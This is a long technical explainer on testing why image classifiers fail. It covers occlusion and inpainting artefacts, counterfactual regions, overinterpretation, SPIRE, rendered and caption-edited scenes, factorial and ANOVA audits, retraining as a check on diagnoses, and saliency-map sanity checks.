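Researchers divided ImageNet photographs into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of the patches. A ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. The "crossword puzzle" label is understandable, since a grid with scattered black squares looks like a crossword.

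The same thing happened across 10,000 photographs. With half of the patches black, the ResNet-50 predicted a few labels far too often, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With only a quarter black, its new predictions had little to do with the picture. Using a single colour or random colours instead of black caused similar problems. Blur caused less bias, but people could still roughly recognise many of the blurred images.

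With a vision transformer, an experimenter can remove an object without filling the gap, by deleting the object's patches after the picture has been divided up. This works because each patch includes its position and the network accepts any number of patches. Jain and colleagues did this with ViT-S, a transformer of similar size to ResNet-50. Its prediction usually stayed the same even when large parts of the picture were missing, and when it changed, the new label was usually related to the old one. Blacking out pixels affected ViT-S's predictions less than ResNet-50's, but more than deleting the patches did.

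Convolutional networks can't skip patches because their filters need a complete grid of pixels, so Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out. Its predictions were much more stable, but a different network may not make the original network's mistake, or may make it for another reason.

Missingness bias can make an explanation unreliable. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the patches that ranked highest. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the rankings from two colours agreed barely more than random rankings would. They then blacked out the highest-ranked patches. This changed the network's predictions about as quickly as blacking out random patches, so the test couldn't distinguish a good explanation from a random one. The test could distinguish them when they used ViT-S and deleted the patches instead of blacking them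 out.

These experiments removed many small patches, while removing an object usually leaves one large hole. The bias was weaker with very large patches, so a single grey box probably distorts predictions less than fifty scattered squares, but it can still matter. Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 COCO photographs and compared the predictions for all other objects before and after. The predictions changed more for a ResNet-50 with black boxes than for a ViT-S with deleted patches. Some of these changes may have been real effects of removing the people, though, because a network can use a person as a cue for other objects.

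If removing the flower changes the classifier's answer to "crossword puzzle", the likely cause is the fill that replaced the flower. A grey patch, for example, may raise only the score for "crossword puzzle". This can change the top label without changing the margin between the correct label and the original wrong one, so it is worth recording both the label and the margin.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the scores and leave the network as it is. They measure the bias as

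B = Σₖ q′ₖ ln(q′ₖ / qₖ)

where qₖ is the share of the original images that receive label k, and q′ₖ is the share after random parts have been removed. Suppose a classifier labels half of a set of brain scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but labels 90% "healthy" after the removal. Then B = 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Without bias it would be 0. In one of their examples, a vision transformer changed its answer from "tumour" to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of a scan and left the tumour visible.

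Their correction replaces the classifier's list of scores s with Ws + b. They choose the matrix W and the constants b so that the corrected answer for a damaged image matches the classifier's answer for the intact one. They fit a separate correction for each share of the image removed. The method needs only the scores, and it reduced the bias on several kinds of medical data. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, W would have a million entries, so they suggest a simpler version when there are many labels. Because the correction is fitted to restore the original answer, it might also hide part of a real effect.

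### Averaging over several fillings

Even a realistic filling is only one of many that would fit. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, therefore treat the removed region as unknown and average over its possible contents:

p(label | rest) = average of p(label | rest, filling)

The average is taken over fillings that a generative model produces from the rest of the picture. The experimenter can average margins in the same way. Suppose five fillings for the missing flower give margins of −3.1, −2.6, −3.4, 1.2 and −2.9. Their average is −2.16, so if the original margin was 2, the effect is 2 − (−2.16) = 4.16.

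The fourth filling stands out, perhaps because the inpainter drew another flower. The formula estimates the classifier's output when it has no information about the region, and such a filling belongs in that estimate because the stem and leaves make a flower there quite likely. To test what happens when the flower is absent, the experimenter has to discard that filling. The other four average −3, which raises the effect to 5.

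### Shadows, remnants and replacement objects

Inpainters redraw objects because they fill a gap with whatever is likely given the surroundings. In the photograph of the freight car, when a patch covered part of the car, the inpainter completed it, and the classifier's probability hardly changed. A saliency map made this way could suggest that no single part of the car matters. *Visual Jenga* (2025) uses this tendency by masking one object at a time, generating many fillings and measuring how varied they are. If the model keeps drawing the same thing, the rest of the scene probably depends on it, as a cup depends on the table under it.

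If the mask removes a flower but leaves the fly standing on it, the inpainter has to fill the space under the fly, and it will likely draw another flower. The selection rules in *Partition-Aware Unlearning* avoid such cases. They require the object to cover 1.5 to 20% of the picture, stay clear of the border and hardly overlap with other objects. Many pictures of flies on flowers would fail the overlap condition.

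Other problems come from the mask. *Zero-Shot Object Removal via Attention Masking, Latent Anchoring, and Refinement* (2026) lists several for its own diffusion-based method. An incomplete mask leaves fragments of the object, and a very large one makes the model generate more of the scene. Shadows and reflections outside the mask stay in the picture.

*Shift-Reliance Alignment* estimates how strongly 30 models rely on context by erasing an object from an image and checking whether they still report it. However, a model may report the object because of a remnant, such as its shadow, rather than the context. Leaving out the images with suspected remnants lowered the average reliance on context from 0.274 to 0.228, about a sixth, but the ranking of the models stayed almost the same.

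Several newer inpainters are designed to remove an object's shadow along with the object. *GeoRemover* (2025) first removes the object from the scene's geometry, then generates the appearance of the new scene. According to *Controllable Multi-Object Insertion for Detection Data Augmentation* (2026), LaMa is the most efficient of four common tools but doesn't model shadows and reflections, while ObjectClear has the best reported results on them. *OSOR* (2026) also removes shadows and runs 10.6 times as fast as ObjectClear because it needs only one denoising step. If the scene is rendered, the experimenter can avoid leftover shadows and reflections by deleting the object's 3D model and rendering again.

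*ClickRemoval* (2026) points out that many studies score object-removal tools by comparing their output with the original photograph, which still contains the object, so a good score doesn't show that the object is gone. Its own test uses about 5,000 images paired with edited versions that lack the object.

General image editors can also alter the picture outside the mask. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects with Google's Nano Banana 2 to study what people and models mention when they describe a scene. It then repeats the removals with the Mask-Aware Transformer, a GAN-based inpainter. The second tool sometimes leaves visible flaws, but the main findings stay the same. Agreement between two different inpainters is better evidence than many fillings from one, which may all share the same fault.

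### Regions that suffice and regions that destroy

So far the experimenter has chosen the object to remove. A program can instead search for the region that matters. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, define two targets for the search:

- The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that allows a confident classification on its own.
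- The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification.

For the misclassified fly, the sufficient region is the smallest one that still produces the label "bee" when everything else is removed. The destroying region is the smallest one whose removal stops "bee" from being the top label. The petals might be both, but the two regions can differ a lot. In a photograph of several seals, part of one seal's face was enough for a classifier to predict "seal" with more than 90% confidence. The program had to remove a much larger region to destroy the label, because the other seals also supported it.

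Both searches balance the size of a region R against a score s for the label:

destroying: minimise s(x without R) + λ|R|

sufficient: minimise −s(R alone) + λ|R|

Here |R| is the area of the region, and λ sets how heavily to penalize a larger area. Chang and colleagues use the log-odds of the label as s. Their method, FIDO, learns the probability that each pixel belongs to the region, and takes about a minute per image.

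A search for a mask that destroys the classification can exploit the classifier's weaknesses. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that changes a photograph of a tabby cat almost invisibly, yet the classifier no longer recognises the cat. They therefore favour smooth masks, and they warn that whatever fills the masked region adds evidence of its own. A green patch, for example, might look like grass and raise the score for animals that often appear on grass, such as giraffes.

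Chang and colleagues found more artefacts with the destroying search. They suspect this search is too easy, because any change that raises one of the other 999 labels is enough, and they used the sufficient search for most of their experiments. Agarwal and Nguyen chose the destroying search because the sufficient search removes the background, so the inpainter has to generate it from the object alone. In their tests with birds, the inpainter put feathers and beaks in the background.

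These weaknesses affect different parts of the method, so it makes sense to run both searches. Phang and colleagues found that their masks located objects best when they trained for both targets together. With an unchanged classifier, the error rate for locating objects was 35.7%, compared with 39.7 to 41.2% for a single target. Restricting the search to whole objects avoids most strange masks, but it misses any cue that isn't an object.

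### Confidence in pixels that mean nothing to people

A sufficient region may contain nothing that a person would recognise. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for the fewest pixels that kept a classifier confident. They started from the full image and replaced the pixels that mattered least with the average colour. The remaining pixels kept their original values, unlike in an adversarial perturbation.

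On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images with ten labels, the networks could reach 99% confidence from fewer than 5% of an image's pixels on average. These pixels were scattered dots in which people could not make out an object. The networks classified images reduced to 5% of their pixels as accurately as the full ones, with slightly higher confidence. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a label in such patterns.

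To test whether the networks were just behaving oddly on nearly blank images, Carter and colleagues trained new networks only on images reduced to 5% of their pixels. These reached 92.5% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way, about the same as networks trained and tested on full images. When the 5% was chosen at random, accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, 10% of the pixels were enough to train a classifier with little loss of accuracy, and many of those pixels lay at the edges of the image.

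The remaining pixels evidently carry information about the label, but some of it may come from how the program chose them. A network had already seen the whole image by then, so the arrangement of the pixels could reveal the network's answer. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a mask's shape can leak information this way in tests that delete pixels.

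The patterns also depend on the individual network. One ResNet-18 classified its own 5% images with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet-18 trained the same way reached only 25.8% on them. Averaging several networks, or randomly hiding pixels during training, made the patterns somewhat more meaningful.

Carter and colleagues found that misclassifications often depend on fewer pixels than correct classifications, so the error in the fly example may come from a few dots at the edge of the picture. If removing the flower, the leaves and every other object one at a time has little effect, the cause may not be an object, or the error may go away only when several objects are removed together.

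### From one picture to a class

Repeating the removal over many images shows whether an object misleads the classifier in general. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, do this with a method called SPIRE. They tested a ResNet-18 that identifies the kinds of object in COCO photographs, and counted how often removing one object changed the prediction of whether another was present.

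Plumb and colleagues' main example is the tennis racket. They took photographs that contained both a racket and people, and covered the people with grey boxes that left the racket visible. The network's answer for "tennis racket" changed in 63% of these photographs. In unedited photographs, the network detected 86.6% of rackets when people were present but only 41.2% when they weren't. In one photograph, a saliency map suggested that the person didn't matter, but the network missed the racket once the person was removed.

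They then tested about 2,700 pairs of objects. In 29 pairs, removing one object changed the answer for the other at least 40% of the time. The average over all pairs was 10.0%, so the grey boxes alone are unlikely to explain the high rates. Comparing against this average is a weaker control than covering a background region of equal size, because people often fill more of a photograph than other objects and leave bigger boxes.

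Some of the 29 would have been hard to guess from the training data. Toothbrushes and people appeared together about as often as expected by chance, yet the network relied on people to recognise toothbrushes. A cat in the image also made it less likely to predict a tie. Conversely, in controlled experiments, the network sometimes did not rely on an object strongly associated with the label.

Counting changed labels works less well for a rare error. Wiles and colleagues found only about one "bee" label in 140 generated flies on flowers, so collecting 100 such errors would take about 14,000 pictures. These errors often have a margin just above zero, so almost any edit can change some of them back to "fly". If removing the flower corrects 70 of the 100 and removing an equal area of background corrects 25, the number of corrections due to the flower itself is closer to 45 than to 70. The average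 change in the margin is also informative for pictures that the classifier labels correctly.

Once SPIRE has found a harmful cue, it retrains the network on edited images. Simply adding photographs with the people covered would create a new cue, because every grey box would then go with a racket. Plumb and colleagues avoid this by balancing the edits. In a controlled example with 200 images, 90 contain both objects, 10 only the racket, 10 only people and 90 neither. SPIRE adds 160 edited copies:

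- 40 of the images with both objects, with the people removed
- 40 of the images with both objects, with the racket removed
- 40 of the images with neither, with a racket added
- 40 of the images with neither, with people added

Each of the four groups then has 90 images, so the presence of people is not correlated with the presence of a racket. The grey box is not correlated with it either, because half of the images with a box contain a racket.

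In the full COCO collection, rackets are too rare for this, and SPIRE only removes objects. It adds δ images with the people removed and δ with the racket removed, choosing δ so that

B / (B + P + δ) = (R + δ) / (R + N + δ)

where B, P, R and N are the numbers of photographs with both objects, only people, only the racket and neither. The left side is the share of images with people that contain a racket, and the right side is the share of images without people that do.

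Plumb and colleagues retrained only the last layer, for all 29 pairs at once. They measured average precision, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct. It rose from 46.2 to 47.3 on photographs weighted so that the misleading object was no help, but fell from 64.1 to 63.7 on ordinary photographs. The difference in detection between photographs with and without the misleading object shrank by about 14%. Average precision also rose from 38.9 to 41.3 on UnRel, a separate collection of photographs of objects in unusual situations.

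The gain was much larger when the network had to distinguish runways from streets. Before retraining, removing the aeroplanes from pictures of runways changed its answer in 50.7% of cases. Retraining raised average precision on the balanced images from 48.9 to 83.2. Plumb and colleagues compared ways of filling the removed area in only one case, and the choice made little difference to retraining. Accuracy was 70.4% with grey boxes and 70.2% with inpainting.

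## Varying several parts of the scene at once

Removing a flower from a misclassified picture shows how much the flower matters when the rest of the scene stays the same. But the picture may also have a green background that makes the label "bee" more likely, and the flower's effect may depend on that background. To find out, the experimenter needs several versions of the scene, with each suspected cue present in some and absent in others.

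### Rebuilding a scene instead of erasing part of it

Researchers can remove the flower by deleting its 3D model and rendering the scene again, with the fly, camera and lamps unchanged. Unlike inpainting, this leaves no stray shadows and doesn't require guessing what the background looks like. Changing the scene before rendering also avoids other editing artefacts. Leclerc and colleagues point out that edits to finished pictures, such as overlays or style transfer, tend to leave artefacts even when researchers make them carefully.

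Erasing the petals' pixels doesn't remove the light that the yellow petals reflect onto the fly's belly. Rebuilding the scene without the flower removes that light too, so it measures the effect of having a flower in the scene at all. But the fly then hovers in mid-air unless the experimenter gives it something else to sit on, and the new perch may also be a cue.

Composite pictures take fewer resources to make than rendered ones. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) used two collections of composites. Waterbirds pastes cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water, and UrbanCars combines a car with a background and a second object. To remove a cue, they rebuilt the picture with the same bird or car and changed only the chosen part.

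### Changing what is in the mug

In the 3DB experiments, the classifier recognised the mug less often when its inside was visible. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that mugs in ImageNet's training photographs usually contain coffee, and suspected that the classifier relied on the coffee. They wrote a control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and rendered the filled mug from viewpoints that showed its inside.

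The ResNet-18's prediction was the same for every liquid at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to classify the mug as a "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. Adding water or milk shifted its predictions towards "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle". The whole experiment, from idea to results, took one person less than a day.

This test would have been hard to do with an inpainter, which would have had to draw each liquid at the right level and angle. But the control sets proportions, so more coffee always means less of something else, and the colour of the liquid changes with its composition. The classifier may be responding to a dark disc inside a pale rim rather than to coffee itself. Rendering cola, or coffee dyed green, would help to separate these explanations. "Cup" is also a defensible label for a mug.

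### Changing one element of a caption

A renderer needs 3D models, so it can't rebuild an ordinary photograph. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) made controlled changes to photographs by editing their captions. A captioning model describes the photograph, and a language model changes one element of the description. The element can be the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium, for example "painting" instead of "photo". A filter rejects changes to words that are close in meaning to the true label.

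Stable Diffusion then makes the new picture. The program first runs the denoising steps backwards to find a noisy latent that leads to the photograph. It adjusts the encoding of the empty text at each step until the forward run closely reproduces the photograph. It then runs forward again with the edited caption, reusing attention patterns from the original run to preserve the layout. The program uses CLIP to check that the picture has changed in the same direction as the caption.

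Prabhu and colleagues tested four models on photographs from 15 ImageNet labels for which classifiers rely heavily on context. As a control, they passed the photographs through the generator without changing the captions.

| Model | Original photographs | Regenerated, same caption | One random word changed | One chosen element changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
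| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

Regeneration alone had almost no effect on accuracy, so the generator's style can't explain the lower figures in the last column. Part of the drop might come from edits that made the original label wrong. Fifteen people looked at 50 of the edited pictures and found the original label still plausible in 95%. If the ResNet-50 had recognised 80% of the remaining 5% before the edit and none of them afterwards, these pictures would account for about 4 points of its 5.8-point drop in accuracy.

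Replacing "car" with "bus" in captions for the label "seat belt" changed the ResNet-50's probability for that label by 31 percentage points on average, although the vehicle was barely visible. In one picture, the probability fell from 96% to 20%.

In another example, the classifier's top answer for huskies pulling a sled was "dogsled", but it answered "standard schnauzer" when schnauzers pulled the sled. Prabhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier relies on the breed. But it isn't a clear failure case, because the edited picture does show schnauzers and ImageNet has a label for them.

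Changing one word can change several things in the picture. When "woman" became "lifeguard", the generator made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. Background edits sometimes altered the wrong region, and people rated them lowest for carrying out the requested change, at 3.3 out of 5.

### Two cues and four pictures

Suppose a renderer produces four versions of the fly, with and without the flower and with a green or a grey background. These invented numbers are the margins of "bee" over "fly":

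| | Grey background | Green background |
|---|---|---|
| No flower | −2 | −1.5 |
| Flower | −0.5 | 1 |

Only the picture with both cues has the positive margin needed for the label "bee". Removing just the flower from it lowers the margin by 2.5, from 1 to −1.5. Replacing just the green background lowers the margin by 1.5, from 1 to −0.5. These effects add up to 4, but removing both cues lowers the margin by only 3.

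The sum is too large because each cue strengthens the other. The flower adds 1.5 to the margin on grey and 2.5 on green. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

I = m(both) − m(flower only) − m(green only) + m(neither) = 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1

Both single removals include this extra point, so adding them counts it twice. Neither cue can be singled out as the cause of the error here, since removing either one corrects it.

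The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a shared result, splits the interaction between the cues. It averages each cue's contribution over every possible order of adding the cues to the scene. The flower adds 1.5 if it comes first and 2.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2. The green background adds 0.5 if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes second, so its value is 1. The two values add up to the full change of 3.

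For n cues, the definition is

φ(O) = average over all orders of [m(earlier cues and O) − m(earlier cues)]

where "earlier cues" are those that come before O in the order. An exact calculation needs 2ⁿ scenes, which is 1,024 for ten cues. With more cues, the experimenter can average over a random sample of orders.

Shapley values divide the interaction between the cues, so they don't show how large it is. A classifier with margins of −2 with neither cue, 0 with only the flower, −1 with only the green background and 1 with both would also have Shapley values of 2 and 1, but its cues don't interact, because the flower adds 2 on either background. Reporting the four margins, or at least the interaction, alongside the Shapley values is therefore useful.

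Whether there is an interaction also depends on whether the effect is measured as a change in margin or in probability. In this second example, the flower raises the margin by 2 on both grey and green. But if "bee" and "fly" are the only labels with a noticeable probability, the flower raises the probability of "bee" by 38 points on grey (from 12% to 50%) and by 46 points on green (from 27% to 73%).

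Accuracy exaggerates the effect of combined cues even more, because the predicted label changes only when the margin crosses zero. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) added a watermark to the Waterbirds pictures so that both the background and the watermark correlated with the label in training. A ResNet-50 reached 98.9% accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Its accuracy was 91.9% when only the background contradicted the label, 97.3% when only the watermark did, and 66.5% when both did. The separate losses add up to 8.6 points, while the combined loss was 32.4 points.

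The margins themselves may still have been nearly additive. In another experiment, Alavi marked pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial cues, such as a coloured tint and a border. He measured how reversing each cue alone affected the classifier's output for each picture, and used these effects to predict its accuracy with several cues reversed. The predictions explained 99.6% of the variation in the measured accuracies.

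### When either cue is enough

An experimenter who removes one cue at a time can miss both cues if either alone is enough to cause the error. Suppose the margin is −1 with neither cue and 2 with the flower, the green background or both. Removing only the flower or replacing only the background leaves the margin at 2, so an experimenter who tries just these two changes would conclude that neither cue matters. Removing both lowers the margin to −1 and corrects the error.

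The interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 − 1 = −3, and the Shapley value of each cue is 1.5. The negative sign means the cues can replace each other. Starting from the bare scene and adding one cue at a time helps here, because adding either one to the grey picture raises the margin from −1 to 2.

Cues can also be redundant for the label without saturating the margin. Suppose eight cues each add 1 to the margin and the insect contributes −2.5, for a total of 5.5. Removing any one cue leaves 4.5, and the label changes only when six are gone. A test that removes one cue at a time therefore detects none of them if it counts changed labels, but detects all eight if it measures the margin.

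Alavi found this pattern in a network trained on pictures with eight artificial cues. In three of five training runs, changing one cue at a time and counting changed labels revealed none of the cues. Comparing the change in margin with the change caused by irrelevant edits revealed all eight. The margin does not reveal the cues in the saturated example with the flower and the green background, where only removing them together or testing the bare scene does.

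### Designs for more than two factors

A factorial design tests factors in planned combinations. The effect of a factor is the average margin of the scenes that have it minus the average of those that don't, so every scene contributes to the estimate for every factor. For the four pictures of the fly, the flower's effect is

(−0.5 + 1)/2 − (−2 − 1.5)/2 = 2

With two cues, this is the same as the Shapley value.

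In the eight-scene plan for five factors that Sarkar describes, three factors, A, B and C, take all their combinations and the other two follow from them. D is the product of A and B, and E is the product of A and C, with + for one setting and − for the other:

| Scene | A (flower) | B (green background) | C | D = A × B | E = A × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − |
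| 3 | − | + | − | − | + |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + |

Sarkar calls this a resolution IV design, meaning one that separates the effects of single factors from the joint effects of pairs, but the rules for D and E don't do this. Suppose D is the direction of the light and has no effect on the margin, while the flower and the background produce the margins in the earlier table. The margin averages −0.5 in scenes 1, 4, 5 and 8, where D is +, and −1 in the other four. The light therefore seems to raise the margin by 0.5, but the difference comes entirely from the interaction between the flower and the background.

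A design has resolution III if it mixes the effects of single factors with the effects of pairs. For five factors, sixteen scenes would be enough to keep these effects separate if the fifth factor is set to the product of the other four.

The flaw doesn't affect Sarkar's published results, because his experiments didn't use the eight-scene plan. They used 5,000 images in one case and 400 in another, with all factors balanced. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether eight images would have been enough.

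### Analysis of variance

Sarkar's audit measures the classifier's loss on each image, which rises as the probability of the true label falls. It then uses analysis of variance to test whether the loss depends on a factor. The images are grouped by the factor's setting, and the test compares the differences between groups with the differences within them:

F = [Σ_g n_g(ℓ̄_g − ℓ̄)² / (G − 1)] / [Σ_g Σ_i (ℓ_gi − ℓ̄_g)² / (N − G)]

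Here ℓ_gi is the loss on image i in group g, ℓ̄_g is the average loss in that group, and ℓ̄ is the overall average. There are N images in G groups, with n_g images in group g. If the factor has no effect, F is usually close to 1.

Suppose the losses are 1 and 3 with light from the left, and 5 and 7 with light from the right. The group averages are 2 and 6, and the overall average is 4. The numerator of F is (2 × 4 + 2 × 4)/1 = 16, and the denominator is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/2 = 2, so F is 8.

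A large F doesn't necessarily mean a large effect, because F also grows with the number of images and with how similar the losses are within each group. Sarkar analyses one factor at a time, so the variation that the other factors cause goes into the denominator of F and can mask a weak effect.

### An audit with planted faults

Sarkar tested the audit on dSprites, a collection of simple pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts. He trained a small network to name the shape and planted two faults in its 30,000 training images. Each shape appeared only in its own third of the horizontal positions, so the network could identify the shape from its position alone. The images also covered only 5 of the 40 possible orientations. The network classified its training images perfectly but reached only 49.9% accuracy on balanced test images.

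| Factor | F before retraining | F after retraining | Planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 219.7 | 8.3 | None (this is the label) |
| Orientation | 45.9 | 20.3 | 35 of 40 orientations missing |
| Size | 5.8 | 26.3 | None |
| Horizontal position | 2.1 | 1.0 | Gives away the shape |
| Vertical position | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |

Before retraining, all five factors had a statistically significant effect. Sarkar first looks for settings that were rare in training and on which the network does badly, then classes any other irrelevant factor with a significant effect as a shortcut. He had planted horizontal position as a shortcut. By his rule, size and vertical position should count as shortcuts too, but he lists neither as a fault. The F value for size was nearly three times that for horizontal position. Someone who didn't know the planted faults would have had no reason to pick horizontal position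 and leave out size.

A significant result shows that a factor affects the loss, but not why. Size, for example, may well affect the loss without being a shortcut, since small shapes are harder to recognise.

The low value for horizontal position probably comes from analysing one factor at a time. A network could look only at position and answer "square" for everything on the left. On balanced images, it would be right about a third of the time at every position, so its average loss would hardly vary from left to right. F would be close to 1 even though the network used only position. The shortcut would appear only in the interaction between shape and position, because the network would classify squares well on the left and hearts badly there. Sarkar acknowledges that single-factor analysis can miss interactions.

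Testing position and shape together would reveal this shortcut, and so would using the score for "square" instead of the loss. An audit of flies alone doesn't have this problem, because every image has the same true label.

After the audit, Sarkar retrained the network with 3,000 extra images. Of these, 2,000 showed varied orientations, and the other 1,000 formed 500 pairs that differed only in horizontal position. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 79.0%, but only to 75.1% when the training also penalised differences between the network's features for the two images in a pair.

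In a second test, on scenes with several objects, that penalty lowered F for background complexity from 89.8 to 9.8, but F for the camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Sarkar suggests that the network switched to other irrelevant cues. Some of the increase may also come from a smaller denominator in F, because the network made very few errors by then.

The same analysis can also test a generator. When Sarkar made the drawing style change an object's size, F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1 and F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. He could detect the fault only by comparing the generator with a perfect version of the same program, because an F of 7.1 alone might just mean that the network has trouble with one style. F for shape also fell, from 8.7 to 4.6, although he hadn't changed the shapes, so shifts of this size can be misleading. Counting the pixels that each object covers would detect this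 entanglement more directly.

### Retraining as a test of the diagnosis

Two methods that did not use the audit's diagnosis raised accuracy above 79.0%, so the rise to that figure does not by itself confirm that the audit found the right faults. Accuracy reached 82.4% when Sarkar added the same number of images drawn at random from the whole balanced collection, and 85.1% with domain randomisation, which varies the irrelevant factors broadly. Sarkar treats both methods as ideal references because they require balanced data, but his audit also required 5,000 balanced images.

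Retraining is a better test of a diagnosis when it includes a rival diagnosis. *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for attributes that are rare in the data and on which a classifier does worse than average. It then edits training photographs to show these attributes while preserving the outlines, uses a vision-language model to reject failed edits, and retrains the classifier.

One task was to decide whether a person in a photograph wears lipstick. Red and yellow hair were both rare, but a classifier based on CLIP had low accuracy only on people with yellow hair. Adding edited pictures with yellow hair raised accuracy on yellow-haired people by 5.14 percentage points, while adding pictures with red hair lowered accuracy on red-haired people by 0.81 points. This supports the diagnosis, because adding pictures of a group helped the one with the suspected weakness and not the other.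 But the red-haired pictures improved accuracy overall and on people with sad expressions, by amounts similar to some of the gains from the yellow-haired pictures.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to tell diagnoses apart. For a ResNet-18, Xu and colleagues added images showing red hair, brown skin or sad expressions. They tested six selections of these attributes, alone or combined, each with three amounts of added images. All 18 versions improved on the original accuracy of 90.68%, by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. Combining all three attributes gave the highest accuracy for only one of the three amounts.

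Even without a diagnosis of its weaknesses, a vision transformer improved from 85.07% to 87.88% accuracy after training with 10,000 generated images of partly covered faces. Training with the same number of *SafeFix* images gave 87.08%. More varied training data can help a classifier whatever its weakness.

Gains on a small group can also be due to luck. In a test with ten ImageNet labels, accuracy on pink objects rose from 69.90% to 74.76%. The group could contain at most 130 of the 2,600 validation images, and the percentages correspond to 72 and 77 correct answers out of 103, a gain of five images. Xu and colleagues also used the same validation images to find the weak groups and measure the improvement, so luck could have inflated the gain, just as it can inflate the failure rates of captions chosen because they failed often.

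In Alavi's experiment with birds and watermarks, retraining with edits to the background and the watermark raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 98.2%. As a control, retraining with the same number of randomly chosen edits raised it to 76.3%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore depended on choosing the right edits.

Correcting only one of several cues can make some results worse. When Alavi varied only the background during training, accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, because the background no longer helped the network overcome the watermark. Accuracy on the worst group still rose to 93.4%, so that figure alone would not have shown the loss.

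A failed repair doesn't mean the diagnosis was wrong either, because the new images may not contain the intended change. When Alavi used a generative model to replace backgrounds, only 14 to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had switched the background to the other kind.

A fair test for the fly would be to train several copies of the classifier on added pictures of flies on flowers, and several others on the same number of added pictures of flies on, say, stones. Both sets should come from the same generator and show flies of the same sizes. As in SPIRE, the added pictures should also include bees without flowers, so that the flower does not become a cue for "fly". If accuracy on new photographs of flies on flowers improves much more in the first group of classifiers than in the second, the flower is a good explanation for the systematic failure. It may still not explain the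 mistake on a particular picture, because retraining changes the classifier that made it.

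## What saliency maps miss, in tests and in theory

A saliency map that highlights the flower under a misclassified fly may look convincing, but nobody has a correct map to compare it with. We can't tell from the map alone whether the classifier relies on the flower, or whether the saliency method highlights any large object with sharp edges and would produce the same map for a classifier that ignores flowers.

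Experimenters can grade a saliency map if they planted the classifier's fault themselves, because they know what a correct map should highlight. They can also train a second classifier without the fault and check that its maps look different.

A simpler test needs no planted fault. It shows whether a map depends on what the classifier has learned, but it can't show that the map is right.

### Maps of a network with random weights

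Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of Inception-v3 with random numbers in 17 stages, from the last layer to the first. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that explains the network's answers should change a great deal. If the map stays the same, it can't help anyone find a fault in the network.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map at every stage. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by one from Grad-CAM. The maps from guided backpropagation also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier.

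For integrated gradients, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The bird in one photograph remained visible in the map after several stages of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar to the original. When they ranked pixels by signed attribution instead, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

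The bird remains visible because integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. If the output is a weighted sum of the pixels and the baseline is black, the attribution of pixel i is wᵢxᵢ, so random weights produce a noisy copy of the picture. Suppose a handwritten digit covers 150 of 784 pixels and the rest are black. The 634 black pixels then have zero attribution whatever the weights are, so the map shows the shape of the digit even for an untrained network.

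Plain gradients can also trace edges without any training. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter across the picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at the pixel in row i and column j is

gᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

where k and l run from −1 to 1, wₖₗ are the filter's weights, and a is 1 where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an even region, a is the same everywhere, so all the pixels have the same gradient. Near an edge, a is 1 at some positions and 0 at others, so the gradient differs from its surroundings even if the weights are random.

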